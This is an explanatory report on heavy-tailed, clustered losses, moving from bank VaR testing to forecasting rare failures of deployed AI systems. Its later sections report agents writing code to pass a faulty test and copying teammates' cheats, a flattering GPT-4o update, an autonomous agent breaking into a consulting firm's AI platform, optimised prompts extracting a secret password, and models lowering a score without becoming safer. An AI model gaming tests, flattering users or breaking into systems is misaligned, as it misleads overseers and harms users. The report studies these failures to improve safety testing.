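| 95% | 50 | 52.5 | 43.2 | 43.1 |
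| 99% | 10 | 16.3 | 7.7 | 8.2 |
| 99.95% | 0.5 | 3.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

The method that assumes normal returns is nearly right at the 95% level, but at 99.95% losses exceed its bound seven times too often. Historical simulation has a different weakness at that level, because it assigns zero probability to any loss larger than the worst in its window. The last method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest observations.

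Persistent volatility explains the clusters. The direction of the market on one day says little about its direction on the next, but large moves tend to follow large moves. The standard model, GARCH, sets

tomorrow's variance = ω + a · (today's shock)² + b · (today's variance),

where the shock is the unexpected part of today's return and ω, a and b are constants. If a + b is 0.99, half of any rise in expected variance remains after 69 trading days, or more than three months.

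Berkowitz and O'Brien fitted a GARCH model to each bank's past profits and losses, without information about its current positions. Between August and October 1998, the model's VaR rose by 80% to 250% at four of the five banks with exceedances, while the banks' own figures changed by between −20% and +30%. In the later crisis, losses still exceeded GARCH limits too often, but no longer in clusters. GARCH has short memory, because the effect of each shock fades exponentially, so long-range dependence was not needed for the banks' limits to fail.

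Long calibration windows slow a bank's response to changes in volatility. Suppose a bank uses historical simulation with 750 days of normal returns, and volatility suddenly doubles. Losses will exceed its 99% VaR on about 12% of days at first, on 8.5% after three months and on 3% after a year. A short window responds faster but may contain no crisis at all. Danielsson and colleagues note that including or excluding October 1987 changed the VaR greatly. That month, the Dow Jones index fell by 30.7% over four trading days, according to *Critical Market Crashes*.

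Rising correlations can increase a portfolio's risk even if no single position becomes more volatile. With 100 equal positions, raising every correlation from 0.1 to 0.7 multiplies the portfolio's standard deviation by about 2.5. The evidence from bank results is less clear. Berkowitz and O'Brien found that the correlation between different banks' daily results was mostly below 0.2, even in the months after the Russian default. It roughly doubled when they compared five-day results, perhaps because the same shock reached different markets on different days, so daily data can make results with a common cause look less related than they are.

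Firms can also create the correlation themselves. Taleb writes that at least 60 people with finance doctorates failed in 1998 using trades and risk methods like LTCM's. If many firms hold the same positions and all sell because they follow the same model, their sales push prices down and cause further losses. Theorists have argued that VaR limits produce such spirals. O'Brien and Szerszen doubt that this effect was strong in 2007 and 2008. The banks' VaRs rose together, but over months, which seems too slow to force sudden joint selling.

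### Scaling one day's risk to ten

Supervisors required a ten-day VaR because a bank may need that long to sell its positions. Banks usually multiply the one-day figure by √10, or about 3.16, because the standard deviation of total losses over h days grows as √h if daily losses are uncorrelated. Positive correlation makes it grow faster, for the same reason that it makes averages less precise. The table shows the correct ten-day factor in five cases. The last two rows apply to very extreme loss levels.

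| Daily losses | Ten-day loss level as a multiple of the one-day level |
|---|---|
| Independent, normal | 3.2 |
| Normal autoregression, φ = 0.3 | 4.2 |
| Normal with long memory, H = 0.75 | 5.6 |
| Independent, tail index 4 | 1.8 |
| Independent, tail index 1.5 | 4.6 |

An extreme ten-day loss under heavy tails usually comes from one very bad day. Ten days give ten chances for such a day, so the probability of exceeding a given loss is ten times as high, and the loss level at a fixed probability rises by a factor of 10 to the power 1/α, where α is the tail index. For this reason Danielsson and colleagues argue that the square-root rule overstates risk when returns are independent and have finite variance. When the variance is infinite, the rule understates risk.

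Market returns have little correlation from day to day, so the rule usually errs because volatility moves in persistent swings. Scaling up today's volatility assumes that it will stay the same for the whole period. Diebold, Hickman and colleagues show in *Converting 1-Day Volatility to h-Day Volatility* that this exaggerates the swings in long-horizon volatility. In the GARCH example with a + b = 0.99, if today's volatility is half its long-run level, the rule understates volatility by about 6% over ten days and 41% over a year. If today's volatility is twice the long-run level, the rule overstates volatility over a year by 38%. The rule's estimates are therefore too low in calm markets, when firms are most tempted to take on more risk.

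### How much data the measures need

In *Why risk is so hard to measure*, Danielsson and Zhou (2017) simulated independent heavy-tailed returns and estimated the risk by historical simulation. The table shows the range that contained 99% of the ratios of estimated to true risk, for a tail index of 2.5.

| Sample | 99% VaR | 99% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 300 days | 0.61 to 2.46 | 0.42 to 3.42 |
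| 4 years | 0.74 to 1.51 | 0.59 to 2.27 |
| 50 years | 0.91 to 1.11 | 0.84 to 1.31 |

The relative error of a VaR estimate is about 1/(α√k), where k is the number of observations beyond the VaR. In 1,000 days of data, only about ten observations lie beyond the 99% VaR. Danielsson and Zhou (2015), an earlier version of the paper, concluded that these estimators need half a century of daily data before the large-sample formulas describe them well. Real returns are also dependent, which increases the uncertainty.

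Errors in the VaR estimate raise the exceedance rate even if the model is right. Kaji and Kang (2020), in *Controlling Tail Risk Measures with Estimation Error*, simulated 200 days of returns and estimated the VaR from them. One of their methods had a true exceedance rate of 1.53%, compared with a target of 1%. They propose replacing the estimate with an upper confidence limit. For example, if a bank computes a 99.5% confidence limit for its 99.5% VaR, the chance of a larger loss is at most 0.5% + 0.5% = 1%. This works only if the confidence limit is valid, which again requires assumptions about tails and dependence.

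A bank can also use uncertainty to understate its risk. Danielsson and Zhou calculate that with a tail index of 4, a bank could report a VaR about 5% too low and still have the intended 89% chance of a green result. With a tail index of 2, which means heavier tails, their formula gives an understatement of about 10%. A bank that wants to understate its risk therefore has a reason to choose assets with heavier tails.

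### The multiplier of three

Supervisors required banks to hold capital of at least three times their average ten-day VaR. According to GlobalCapital's *Market Risk Capital*, comparisons with banks' actual results and stress tests supported this choice. In 1997, after the rule was in place, Stahl offered a mathematical justification based on Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with finite variance.

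*A one-sided Vysochanskii-Petunin inequality with financial applications* (Mercadier and Strobel, 2021) gives a one-sided version of the argument. If losses have mean zero and standard deviation σ, the level they exceed with probability p is at most σ√(1/p − 1). For p = 1% this is 9.95σ, compared with 2.33σ for a normal distribution, so a bank that wrongly assumed normality could cover the worst case by multiplying its VaR by 4.3. For p = 5% the factor is 2.7. If the distribution has only one peak, as most return distributions do, the factors fall to 2.8 and 1.7.

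Danielsson and colleagues called the multiplier needlessly conservative because it guards against bizarre distributions that do not resemble market returns. They also thought it discouraged better models, since the multiplier was at least three even for the best model, and a bad backtest could raise it by no more than one.

A more serious problem for safety is that the justification assumes the bank knows σ. During the crisis, the average VaR at two of O'Brien and Szerszen's five banks was at most 30% of the loss that those banks exceeded on 1% of days. Three times that VaR would still have been below the correct one-day figure, although scaling to ten days added a further margin. Mercadier and Strobel found no violations in more than ten million checks of their single-peak limit against stock returns. But they took the standard deviation and the VaR from the same window of past data, so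 the checks do not show whether the limit would have covered the next day's loss.

### Stressed data, expected shortfall and scenarios

After the crisis, the Basel rules added a second capital charge based on a "stressed" VaR, which a bank calculates from a 12-month period of severe market stress. Required capital therefore no longer falls as far when markets are calm. But a year contains only two or three days beyond the 99% level, so the estimate is very uncertain. The charge also protects only against crises that resemble the chosen period, and a new product may have no history from that period.

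The next set of rules, Basel III, replaced the 99% VaR with the 97.5% expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days. Danielsson and Zhou accept that expected shortfall is harder for banks to manipulate, but doubt that it adds much information in practice. The two measures differ by only 0.5% for normal returns and by 11% for a t distribution with three degrees of freedom.

Expected shortfall is also harder to estimate under heavy tails. The variance of its relative error, compared with that of the VaR it replaced, is

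4(α − 1) / (5(α − 2)).

The ratio is above 1 when the tail index is below 6, as it was for every stock they studied. At the average index of 3.31, the ratio is 1.4, so estimating expected shortfall with the same precision takes about 40% more data. The ratio grows without limit as the index approaches 2.

Expected shortfall is also harder to test than VaR. To test VaR, a supervisor can record whether each day's loss exceeded it. To test expected shortfall, the supervisor must average the few losses in the tail and compare that average with the estimated one, and both are uncertain. O'Brien and Szerszen's expected-shortfall estimates were fairly accurate before the crisis but too low during it.

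In a stress test, a bank calculates what it would lose in a specified scenario, such as a repeat of October 1987, without estimating the scenario's probability. The Basel Committee's *Application guidance*, in force from December 2019, required stress tests for trading portfolios whose value depends on correlations between borrowers. Unlike a historical window, a stress test can include a combination of events that has never occurred. But someone has to think of the scenario, and surviving the tested scenarios gives the bank no information about how likely other scenarios are.

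### When pooling increases the danger

Banks and insurers rely on diversification because losses in one place rarely coincide with losses everywhere else. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) explains that spreading exposure across independent, identically distributed losses makes the total less variable if the losses have a finite mean. If the mean is infinite, diversification can do the opposite. Ibragimov proved this in 2005 for positive losses with one-sided stable distributions, a heavy-tailed family. Chen, Embrechts and Wang proved it in *An unexpected stochastic dominance* (2022) for all Pareto losses with a tail index of 1 or less.

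The simplest case has a short proof. Two people face independent losses X and Y of at least 1, and each loss exceeds x with probability 1/x. They agree to share the total equally.

1. Each person now pays (X + Y)/2. Since both losses are at least 1, this is at least x whenever either loss is at least 2x − 1.
2. The chance that at least one loss is that large is 2/(2x − 1) − 1/(2x − 1)².
3. For every x above 1, this is greater than 1/x, the chance without sharing.

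Sharing losses raises each person's chance of paying more than 10 from 10% to about 11.5%. Each pays only half of their own large loss, but also pays half of the other person's. When the tail index is 3, the same agreement cuts that chance from one in 1,000 to about one in 3,000.

Pooling n independent risks multiplies the chance of exceeding a given very large loss by about n to the power 1 − α, where α is the tail index. With ten risks, this factor is 0.01 when α is 3 and 3.2 when α is 0.5. Chen and colleagues also prove that pooling identically distributed losses with a finite mean can never raise the probability of exceeding every level, whatever their dependence, except in the trivial case where the losses are all equal. This is because pooling leaves a finite mean unchanged, while a loss that was more likely to exceed every level would have a higher mean.

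*Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025) describes an extension of the result to Pareto losses with different distributions, and *Risk diversification for infinitely divisible distributions* (2026) reports extensions to several other families of losses.

Real losses have a maximum, so their mean is finite and the theorem does not strictly apply. But the proof above still works for losses up to about half the maximum. If the maximum is a billion times the smallest loss, pooling two risks raises the probability of almost every loss that a firm could survive. Stock returns are not this heavy-tailed, since the lowest tail index in Danielsson and Zhou's data was 1.71. Researchers have used infinite-mean models for nuclear accidents, fraud and some catastrophes.

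### What carries over to AI testing

An AI evaluator can use the cluster tests directly. Ten failures in 1,000 episodes are more worrying if they all followed one software update than if they were scattered, but the failure count is the same in both cases. A failure rate averaged over the past year also responds slowly to changes in risk, as historical simulation does.

Shared models may be a bigger problem for AI than for banks. Banks that used similar methods still held different portfolios, but thousands of organisations can deploy the same AI model. One flaw can then affect them all on the same day, so adding more customers provides little diversification.

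The comparison between bank risk and AI risk fails because banks have better data. A bank gets about 250 results a year, each measured in money and known by the next day, and it can look up decades of market prices for many of its assets. Harm from an AI system may go unnoticed for months, and there is no agreed unit for measuring it. A new model may also behave so differently that its predecessor's record is of little use.

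The loss levels differ too. A supervisor who tests a 99% VaR over 250 days expects 2.5 exceedances. An evaluator testing a loss limit that should fail once in a million episodes would need 2.5 million episodes to expect the same number.

Unlike banks, which cannot rerun 2007, AI evaluators can run millions of test episodes and repeat them under different conditions. But extra episodes help only if they include the conditions that cause the worst losses. Banks have the same problem despite their long records. Informa Connect reports that a country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, has a systemic financial crisis in one year out of 43 on average. At that rate, 20 years of data give a bank about 5,000 daily results but include an average of fewer than 0.5 crises.

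## Are harms from deployed AI heavy-tailed, and do they come in clusters?

Nobody appears to have published a tail index for losses caused by deployed AI systems. The evidence on severity is thin and comes from news reports, lawsuits and insurers. The evidence on clustering is better, because several recent failures clearly had a common cause.

### Fewer incidents per use, larger losses

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, argues that incidents are becoming rarer per unit of use while the worst ones are becoming more costly.

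The evidence for the first claim is an index of incidents that combines entries in the public AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and misuse reports and account bans from OpenAI and Anthropic. Between 2023 and 2025 this index rose 3.8-fold, while an index of usage rose 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. With any one data series left out, the fall is still between 69% and 89%. But the trend is based on three annual figures, and the incident index mixes actual harms with misuse that a company stopped and with unproven allegations.

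The second claim rests on examples. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025 a Minnesota solar company was suing Google, claiming that false statements in AI search results had lost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Trout and colleagues expect that some of the wrongful-death suits now before the courts could each settle for millions or tens of millions.

The largest recorded loss can grow because there are more incidents, even if the tail is no heavier. The largest of n losses from a power law with tail index α typically grows as n to the power 1/α, so if the index is 1, four times as many incidents make the largest loss about four times as large. The increase from an airline refund to tens of millions is far greater than that, which fits Trout and colleagues' explanation that people now use AI for more consequential tasks. But a few prominent cases are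 not a representative sample, and the larger figures are allegations or forecasts.

Even if incidents per use fall by 80%, the expected loss per use rises if the average loss per incident becomes more than five times as large. Current data are not enough to tell whether this has happened. Trout and colleagues caution that the falling ratio of incidents to use does not show how losses are distributed, and they say only that the distribution could become heavy-tailed.

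Insurance claims would be the natural source for a better estimate, but as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was "silent coverage", meaning older policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it. Many insurers are now excluding AI from those policies. Where they do cover it, they typically limit coverage to tens of millions of dollars. These limits hide the size of the largest losses, since an insurer records a $2 billion loss under a $50 million policy as $50 million.

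### Cyber losses as a proxy

Losses from cyber incidents are the closest comparison to harms from deployed AI, because both spread through shared software and often fall under the same insurance policies. Two studies cited in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* estimated the tail index of cyber losses at between 0.6 and 0.7, low enough that pooling the losses increases risk. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) also found indices below 1 in losses from 2008 to 2020, and concluded that the mean is generally infinite regardless of business sector.

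Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used a language model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 events that hit several organisations at once. Because policy limits and deductibles distort the recorded amounts, they measured each event by its number of victims, adjusted for the number of claims in each year. The best-fitting power law has a tail index of 0.74, so an event ten times larger is only 5.5 times rarer.

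This is weaker evidence for an infinite mean than it seems. A log-normal distribution, which has a finite mean, fits the data about as well. The data also count victims rather than money, and Henderson and colleagues cite evidence that the loss per record falls as data breaches get larger. If the loss per victim halved with every tenfold increase in victims, the index for money would be about 1.06, just high enough for a finite mean. Extrapolation is very uncertain too. Henderson and colleagues estimate that an event 100 times larger than the largest in their data would happen about once every 206 years, but the standard deviation of that estimate is 621 years.

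AI agents can also cause losses that cyber records rarely contain, such as those from deaths or bad professional advice. The cyber figures are a good reason not to assume that AI losses are light-tailed, but they do not provide a tail index for AI losses.

### Theoretical arguments for heavy tails

*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI system with a control parameter, such as its computing power or the intensity of attacks on it. The loss is zero until the parameter passes a threshold, and then the system jumps to a harmful state. Whether this produces a heavy tail depends on how the loss varies with d, the distance past the threshold.

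If the loss is 1/d, it exceeds y whenever d is below 1/y. If d is equally likely to take any small positive value, the probability of such a loss is proportional to 1/y, which is a power law with a tail index of 1. In Perrier's main example, however, the harmful state grows as the square root of d, so a large loss requires a large d. If the loss is proportional to that state, it is heavy-tailed only if d is, and the square root makes its tail lighter. For example, if d has a tail index of 1.5, the loss has an index of 3. The paper has no data showing which case applies to AI.

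Shared infrastructure could also make harms heavy-tailed. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could reach thousands of businesses. If faults affect products at random and the number of users per product follows a power law, the number of victims per fault follows the same power law. Each company runs several families of models, and most application developers keep a backup from another provider, which may limit the damage, though different models may make the same mistakes. Trout and colleagues report no major loss so far from a weakness common to all AI agents, only demonstrations by researchers.

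Even a well-estimated tail would describe only the kinds of harm that have already occurred. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that analysts cannot yet list the possible catastrophes from advanced AI, let alone assign probabilities to them. They propose that one group write detailed scenarios and that insurance underwriters independently estimate the probability and cost of each. They start from a standard insurance model in which events arrive independently at a constant rate. In its simplest version, loss sizes follow an exponential distribution, so an analyst who used it would be assuming that harms are neither clustered nor heavy-tailed.

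### One cause, many failures

A shared model version is the simplest cause of clusters. In 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then reversed the update a week later because many users found that it flattered them and could reinforce delusions. Shared software around the model also causes clusters. Trout and colleagues describe a vulnerability that affected every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce platform and could have exposed customer data.

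They also report that an autonomous agent broke into Lilli, an AI platform used by more than 40,000 people at the consulting firm McKinsey. Within two hours, the agent could read and change the database, including the instructions that govern the AI's behaviour. An attacker with that access could have made a single edit that altered the answers given to every user.

The systems that run the models can also fail. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) classified 156 high-severity incidents in a cloud service for language models by cause, such as infrastructure faults and wrong model settings. Such incidents can disrupt thousands of customer requests.

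Driverless cars provide a physical example. In June 2026 Waymo recalled more than 3,800 robotaxis after its cars drove into highway construction zones at least 13 times (ABC7 San Francisco, *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis*, 2026). The company paused freeway service and prepared a software update (Miller, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*, 2026). In November it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

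An evaluator who treats each car as a separate observation would see dependence in these data, because the whole fleet runs the same software. The same events would look heavy-tailed to an insurer who adds up all the losses from one fault.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also copy one another's failures. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions told agents to report a task they could not complete and not to write code to fit particular tests. An agent cheated if it wrote such code to make the faulty test pass.

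Most experiments used the OpenAI model gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. If half of all teams had an accepted cheat on record, outcomes within a team would have a correlation of about 0.81. A team of 16 would then provide about as much evidence on the overall cheating rate as 1.2 independent agents, according to the equal-correlation formula.

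Detecting the cheat gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats in the record still cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents submitted honest work, and the record did not show which submissions had passed. On the first of two problems, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share at that later point was 12%.

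In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Which agents had a cheating neighbour depended on how the cheating spread, not on random assignment, so something other than exposure may explain some of the gap. The team experiments are better evidence that exposure causes cheating, because Vaid controlled what each agent saw.

None of 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. An evaluator who had tested only that problem and applied the rule of three would have put the cheating rate below 0.1%.

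Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so we don't know how often such outbreaks start among deployed agents.

### Why incident counts are not arrival data

To test for clusters as bank supervisors do, an analyst needs to know when each failure happened and how many chances there were to fail. For the Waymo cases, that would mean knowing the date of each entry into a closure, the software version and the number of closures the cars passed. Published incident counts don't reliably include the timing or the number of chances.

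The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers and news coverage, so its count rises when AI attracts attention, while failures that have become routine may go unreported. Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting is the larger effect. A company's own figures rise when it improves its detection. Lawsuits depend on lawyers' interest as well as on harm, and often end months or years after the event. Many agent failures are also silent, because the agent keeps running and produces plausible but wrong results.

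A burst of reports may come from one widely covered story, and many failures may go unnoticed at first in a month with few reports. A Hurst exponent fitted to counts of these reports might therefore mostly measure the persistence of press attention.

### Clusters without long memory

Failures with a shared cause do not establish long-range dependence. If developers always remove a fault within 90 days, two failures more than 90 days apart cannot share it, so the correlations it creates have a finite sum. The effect of imitation may also fade quickly. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents moved on to a second problem in the same conversation, without teammates' code to read. The cheating rate was 70% among agents that had been shown an accepted cheat on the first problem and 32% among the others. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

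Long memory could arise if the lifetimes of faults were heavy-tailed. Under Feutrill and Roughan's relation for Markov chains, a tail index of 1.5 for those lifetimes would correspond to an H of 0.75. Trout and colleagues mention evidence for and against such lifetimes: AI models have found software vulnerabilities that survived decades of expert review, but AI developers rebuild large parts of their systems every few months.

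There appears to be no published estimate of long memory in AI failures. The closest work is *Characterizing Honeypot-Captured Cyber Attacks* (Zhan, Xu and Xu, 2016), which found long-range dependence in attacks on 166 internet addresses of decoy computers. It tested for the sudden shifts and slow trends that can imitate such dependence, but its data cover only five periods averaging 44 days and count attempted rather than successful attacks. *Fractal Patterns May Illuminate the Success of Next-Token Prediction* (2024) estimated a median H of 0.70 for language, but this measures dependence in text, not in model errors.

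Better records would not fully solve the problem, because long memory is defined for stationary series, and AI usage has more than quadrupled each year by Trout and colleagues' index. A trend that strong can look like long memory. Telling the two apart from short-lived clusters still matters for testing, because an evaluator can regain precision by testing across many software versions and periods if clusters are short-lived, but would gain much less from the same effort under long memory.

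## Can a small test predict the worst failure in a large deployment?

Public records of AI harms are too sparse to estimate a tail index, so evaluators have to extrapolate from tests to predict the worst failures. Counting failures gives only a loose bound. If a system passes all 1,000 prompts in a test, the rule of three puts the upper bound on its failure rate at about 0.3% with 95% confidence, which still allows three million failures in a deployment of a billion prompts. Recent methods get more information from the same test by measuring how close the system came to failing on each prompt.

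### Extreme value theory

The methods borrow from extreme value theory, which also supplied the fitted power-law tails that Danielsson and colleagues tested on stock portfolios. Its central theorem concerns the largest of n independent draws, shifted and rescaled as n grows. If the distribution of that maximum settles down to a limit, the limit belongs to one of three families:

- Gumbel, for exponential, normal and log-normal tails, among others.
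- Fréchet, for power-law tails.
- Reverse Weibull, for tails that end at a maximum, such as that of a uniform distribution.

A companion result describes all the values above a high threshold. The chance that such a value exceeds the threshold by more than y is approximately

(1 + ξy/s)^(−1/ξ),

where s is a scale and ξ is a shape. This is the generalised Pareto distribution. A power law with tail index α has ξ = 1/α, a tail with a maximum has a negative ξ, and as ξ approaches 0 the formula becomes exp(−y/s).

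Suppose 1% of losses exceed the threshold. The table shows how far above it the rarer losses lie, in multiples of s.

| Shape ξ | Level exceeded once in 1,000 | Level exceeded once in a million |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (maximum at 2) | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 0 (exponential) | 2.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 (power law, index 2) | 4.3 | 198 |

A test of 1,000 cases has only about ten losses above the threshold. With ten losses, the standard error of an estimate of ξ near zero is about 0.3, so the data can hardly distinguish the three rows, even though their one-in-a-million levels differ by a factor of 100. Extrapolation therefore assumes that the chosen tail shape continues beyond the data. It also assumes that the draws are independent and that future draws come from the same distribution.

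### Forecasting from near misses

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies this theory to prompts. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one on another try. The method uses the probability of a harmful answer, even when it is tiny.

1. For each test prompt, find the elicitation probability p, which is the chance that an answer to it shows the behaviour in question. If the behaviour is one specific sentence, the model's own word probabilities give p directly. Otherwise the evaluator has to sample many answers.
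2. Convert p to a score, −ln(−ln p). The score rises without limit as p approaches 1 and falls without limit as p approaches 0.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and estimate how rare each one is from its rank. In a test of 1,000 prompts, about one prompt in 1,000 reaches the highest score and one in 100 reaches the tenth.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of this rarity against the score. The line is the Gumbel assumption, since it gives the scores an exponential tail.
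5. To forecast the worst of n prompts, extend the line to a rarity of one in n and convert the score back to a probability.

Suppose a developer tests a cooking assistant on 1,000 prompts to find out whether it will ever answer in rhyme, and the ten highest scores happen to lie exactly on a line.

| Rarity of the prompt | −ln p | Score | Chance of a rhyme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (tested) | 12 | −2.48 | 1 in 163,000 |
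| 1 in 1,000 (tested) | 6 | −1.79 | 1 in 403 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 3 | −1.10 | 1 in 20 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 1.5 | −0.41 | 1 in 4.5 |

Each tenfold increase in rarity halves −ln p. A developer who drew one answer per test prompt would almost certainly see no rhymes. Yet the line predicts that the worst of 100,000 prompts will produce a rhyme more than a fifth of the time. Across all 100,000 prompts, the chance that at least one answer rhymes is roughly 90%. Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk, which can be high even when no single prompt is likely to cause the behaviour.

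### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote up to 100,000 prompts for each substance. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for four Anthropic models.

The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

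The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% figure covers the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Most of the probabilities were small because the target was usually one exact sentence, such as a statement of how to make a particular gas. In a smaller experiment that counted any answer containing a key ingredient or step, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. In 75% of cases, those forecasts were right about whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

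The method also worked on questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down, when the prompts were 100,000 different sets of instructions from hypothetical developers. Its average error in predicting the highest probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The questions were multiple-choice, so the answers may not reflect what a model would do with real tools.

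In every experiment, the test and deployment prompts came from the same source, and the deployment was at most 1,000 times larger than the test. Forecasting from 1,000 prompts to a billion, a deployment a million times larger than the test, would mean extrapolating twice as far on a logarithmic scale.

### Three sources of error

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) divides the error in such forecasts into error from noise, from curvature of the tail, and from rare kinds of input that the test lacks.

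The forecasts are noisy even if the scores follow the line perfectly, because the method treats the highest of 1,000 test scores as a one-in-1,000 score when it may be much rarer or more common. On average, this makes the forecasts too high. By their formula, when the deployment is 100 times the size of the test, the average forecast score would be correct for a deployment about eight times larger than the actual one. In the rhyming example, that score corresponds to a probability of 0.45 instead of 0.22. This bias may be why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low only a third of the time.

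Schwarzer and Niekum derive corrections that remove the bias, but the random error is still large. With 44 test prompts and 891 deployment prompts, the typical error is equivalent to misjudging the size of the deployment by a factor of 25, or 14 after correction. Part of this error comes from which prompts the deployment happens to contain, and no forecasting method can remove that part.

The fitted line predicts too high a worst score when the tail of the scores is lighter than exponential, and too low a one when the tail is heavier. For normal and log-normal scores, this error becomes small relative to the noise as the test grows. For power-law scores and scores with a maximum, it stays comparable to the noise at every test size. Fitting a generalised Pareto distribution instead of a line can help, but it adds one more parameter to estimate from the same few scores.

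No choice of curve helps with a kind of input that the test does not contain. Suppose one cooking prompt in 20,000 quotes a poem, and the assistant answers 90% of those in rhyme. A test of 1,000 prompts contains no such prompt 95% of the time, while a deployment of 100,000 contains at least one 99% of the time. About 94% of the time, therefore, the developer would fit a line to ordinary prompts alone and forecast a highest probability of around 0.22 when the true value was 0.9. In general, if a fraction q of inputs are of the rare kind, a test of m inputs misses them and a deployment of n includes them with probability of about

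e^(−mq) · (1 − e^(−nq)).

### Eleven models and real prompts

To test real traffic, Schwarzer and Niekum took English prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. They tested six Qwen3 models and five Gemma 3 models, with between 270 million and 32 billion parameters, and scored the probability that each model's answer would begin with an offensive word.

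For all eleven models, the forecast was too low at some of the deployment sizes tested. At each model's worst size, the highest probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

This result is limited evidence against the method, because the forecasts used only 44 test prompts, fewer than in any of Jones and colleagues' experiments, and the factors are for the deployment size at which each model did worst. A separate analysis of the smallest Qwen3 model used nearly the same score and deployments ten times the size of the test. Its average forecast was too low from 1,000 prompts, slightly too high from 5,000 and much too high from 25,000. Forecasts of answer length and of a toxicity rating were also too high on average from 5,000 prompts, perhaps because those scores have a maximum and the line can extend past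 it.

Jones and colleagues generated all the prompts for a substance from the same instructions, whereas WildChat prompts come from many people with different aims. A mixed source seems more likely to contain kinds of prompt that a small test misses. But the WildChat results change sign, so an evaluator cannot assume the error is on the safe side.

### Training the model to fit the forecast

If a model's behaviour on common prompts says little about its behaviour on rare ones, no forecast based only on common prompts can succeed. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model to make it easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of training prompts into a small test set and a large pretend deployment, use the test set to forecast the highest scores in the pretend deployment, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's squared error.

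A model could also become more predictable by failing more often. In an early version of the training, the forecasts improved while the highest probability of failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method prevents this by using only adjustments that would lower a prompt's risk.

In the main language-model experiment, the model had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts contained text that an algorithm had optimised to extract the password, so a test of 44 prompts usually included none of them. On passwords not used in training, the method cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. The typical forecast was off by a factor of about 57 before and about 1.8 afterwards. Training the model directly to leak less cut the squared error by a factor of less than 6, as did correcting the forecast without changing the model.

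The training also lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, as did training directly against leaks. When the probability is that low, a forecast that is off by a factor of 57 would hardly affect a decision about safety, so in this experiment the lower risk matters far more than the better forecast.

In a simulated maze with rare, trap-filled layouts, the new method cut the squared error by a factor of 14, about the same as the factor of 15 from ordinary training to earn more reward. Adding a simple correction to the forecast raised the factor to 52 for the new method and 26 for ordinary training.

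A gentler version is meant to straighten the tail while barely changing the model. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in a harder password game and 3.2 on toxic WildChat prompts, where the forecast improved for 33 of 40 sets of prompts not used in training. An earlier attempt on WildChat produced much larger gains but broke the models, and Schwarzer and Niekum don't count those gains as evidence. In a check of three of the four model sizes, the trained models gave no usable answers to 16 everyday prompts and mostly produced only asterisks. The penalty meant to preserve normal behaviour applied to a different part of the output from the one being scored.

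A model can also learn to lower its score without becoming safer. The password score covers only the first word or word fragment of the reply, so a model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. A search of 8,064 longer replies from each of several models found the password in 388 of the original model's replies and none of the trained model's.

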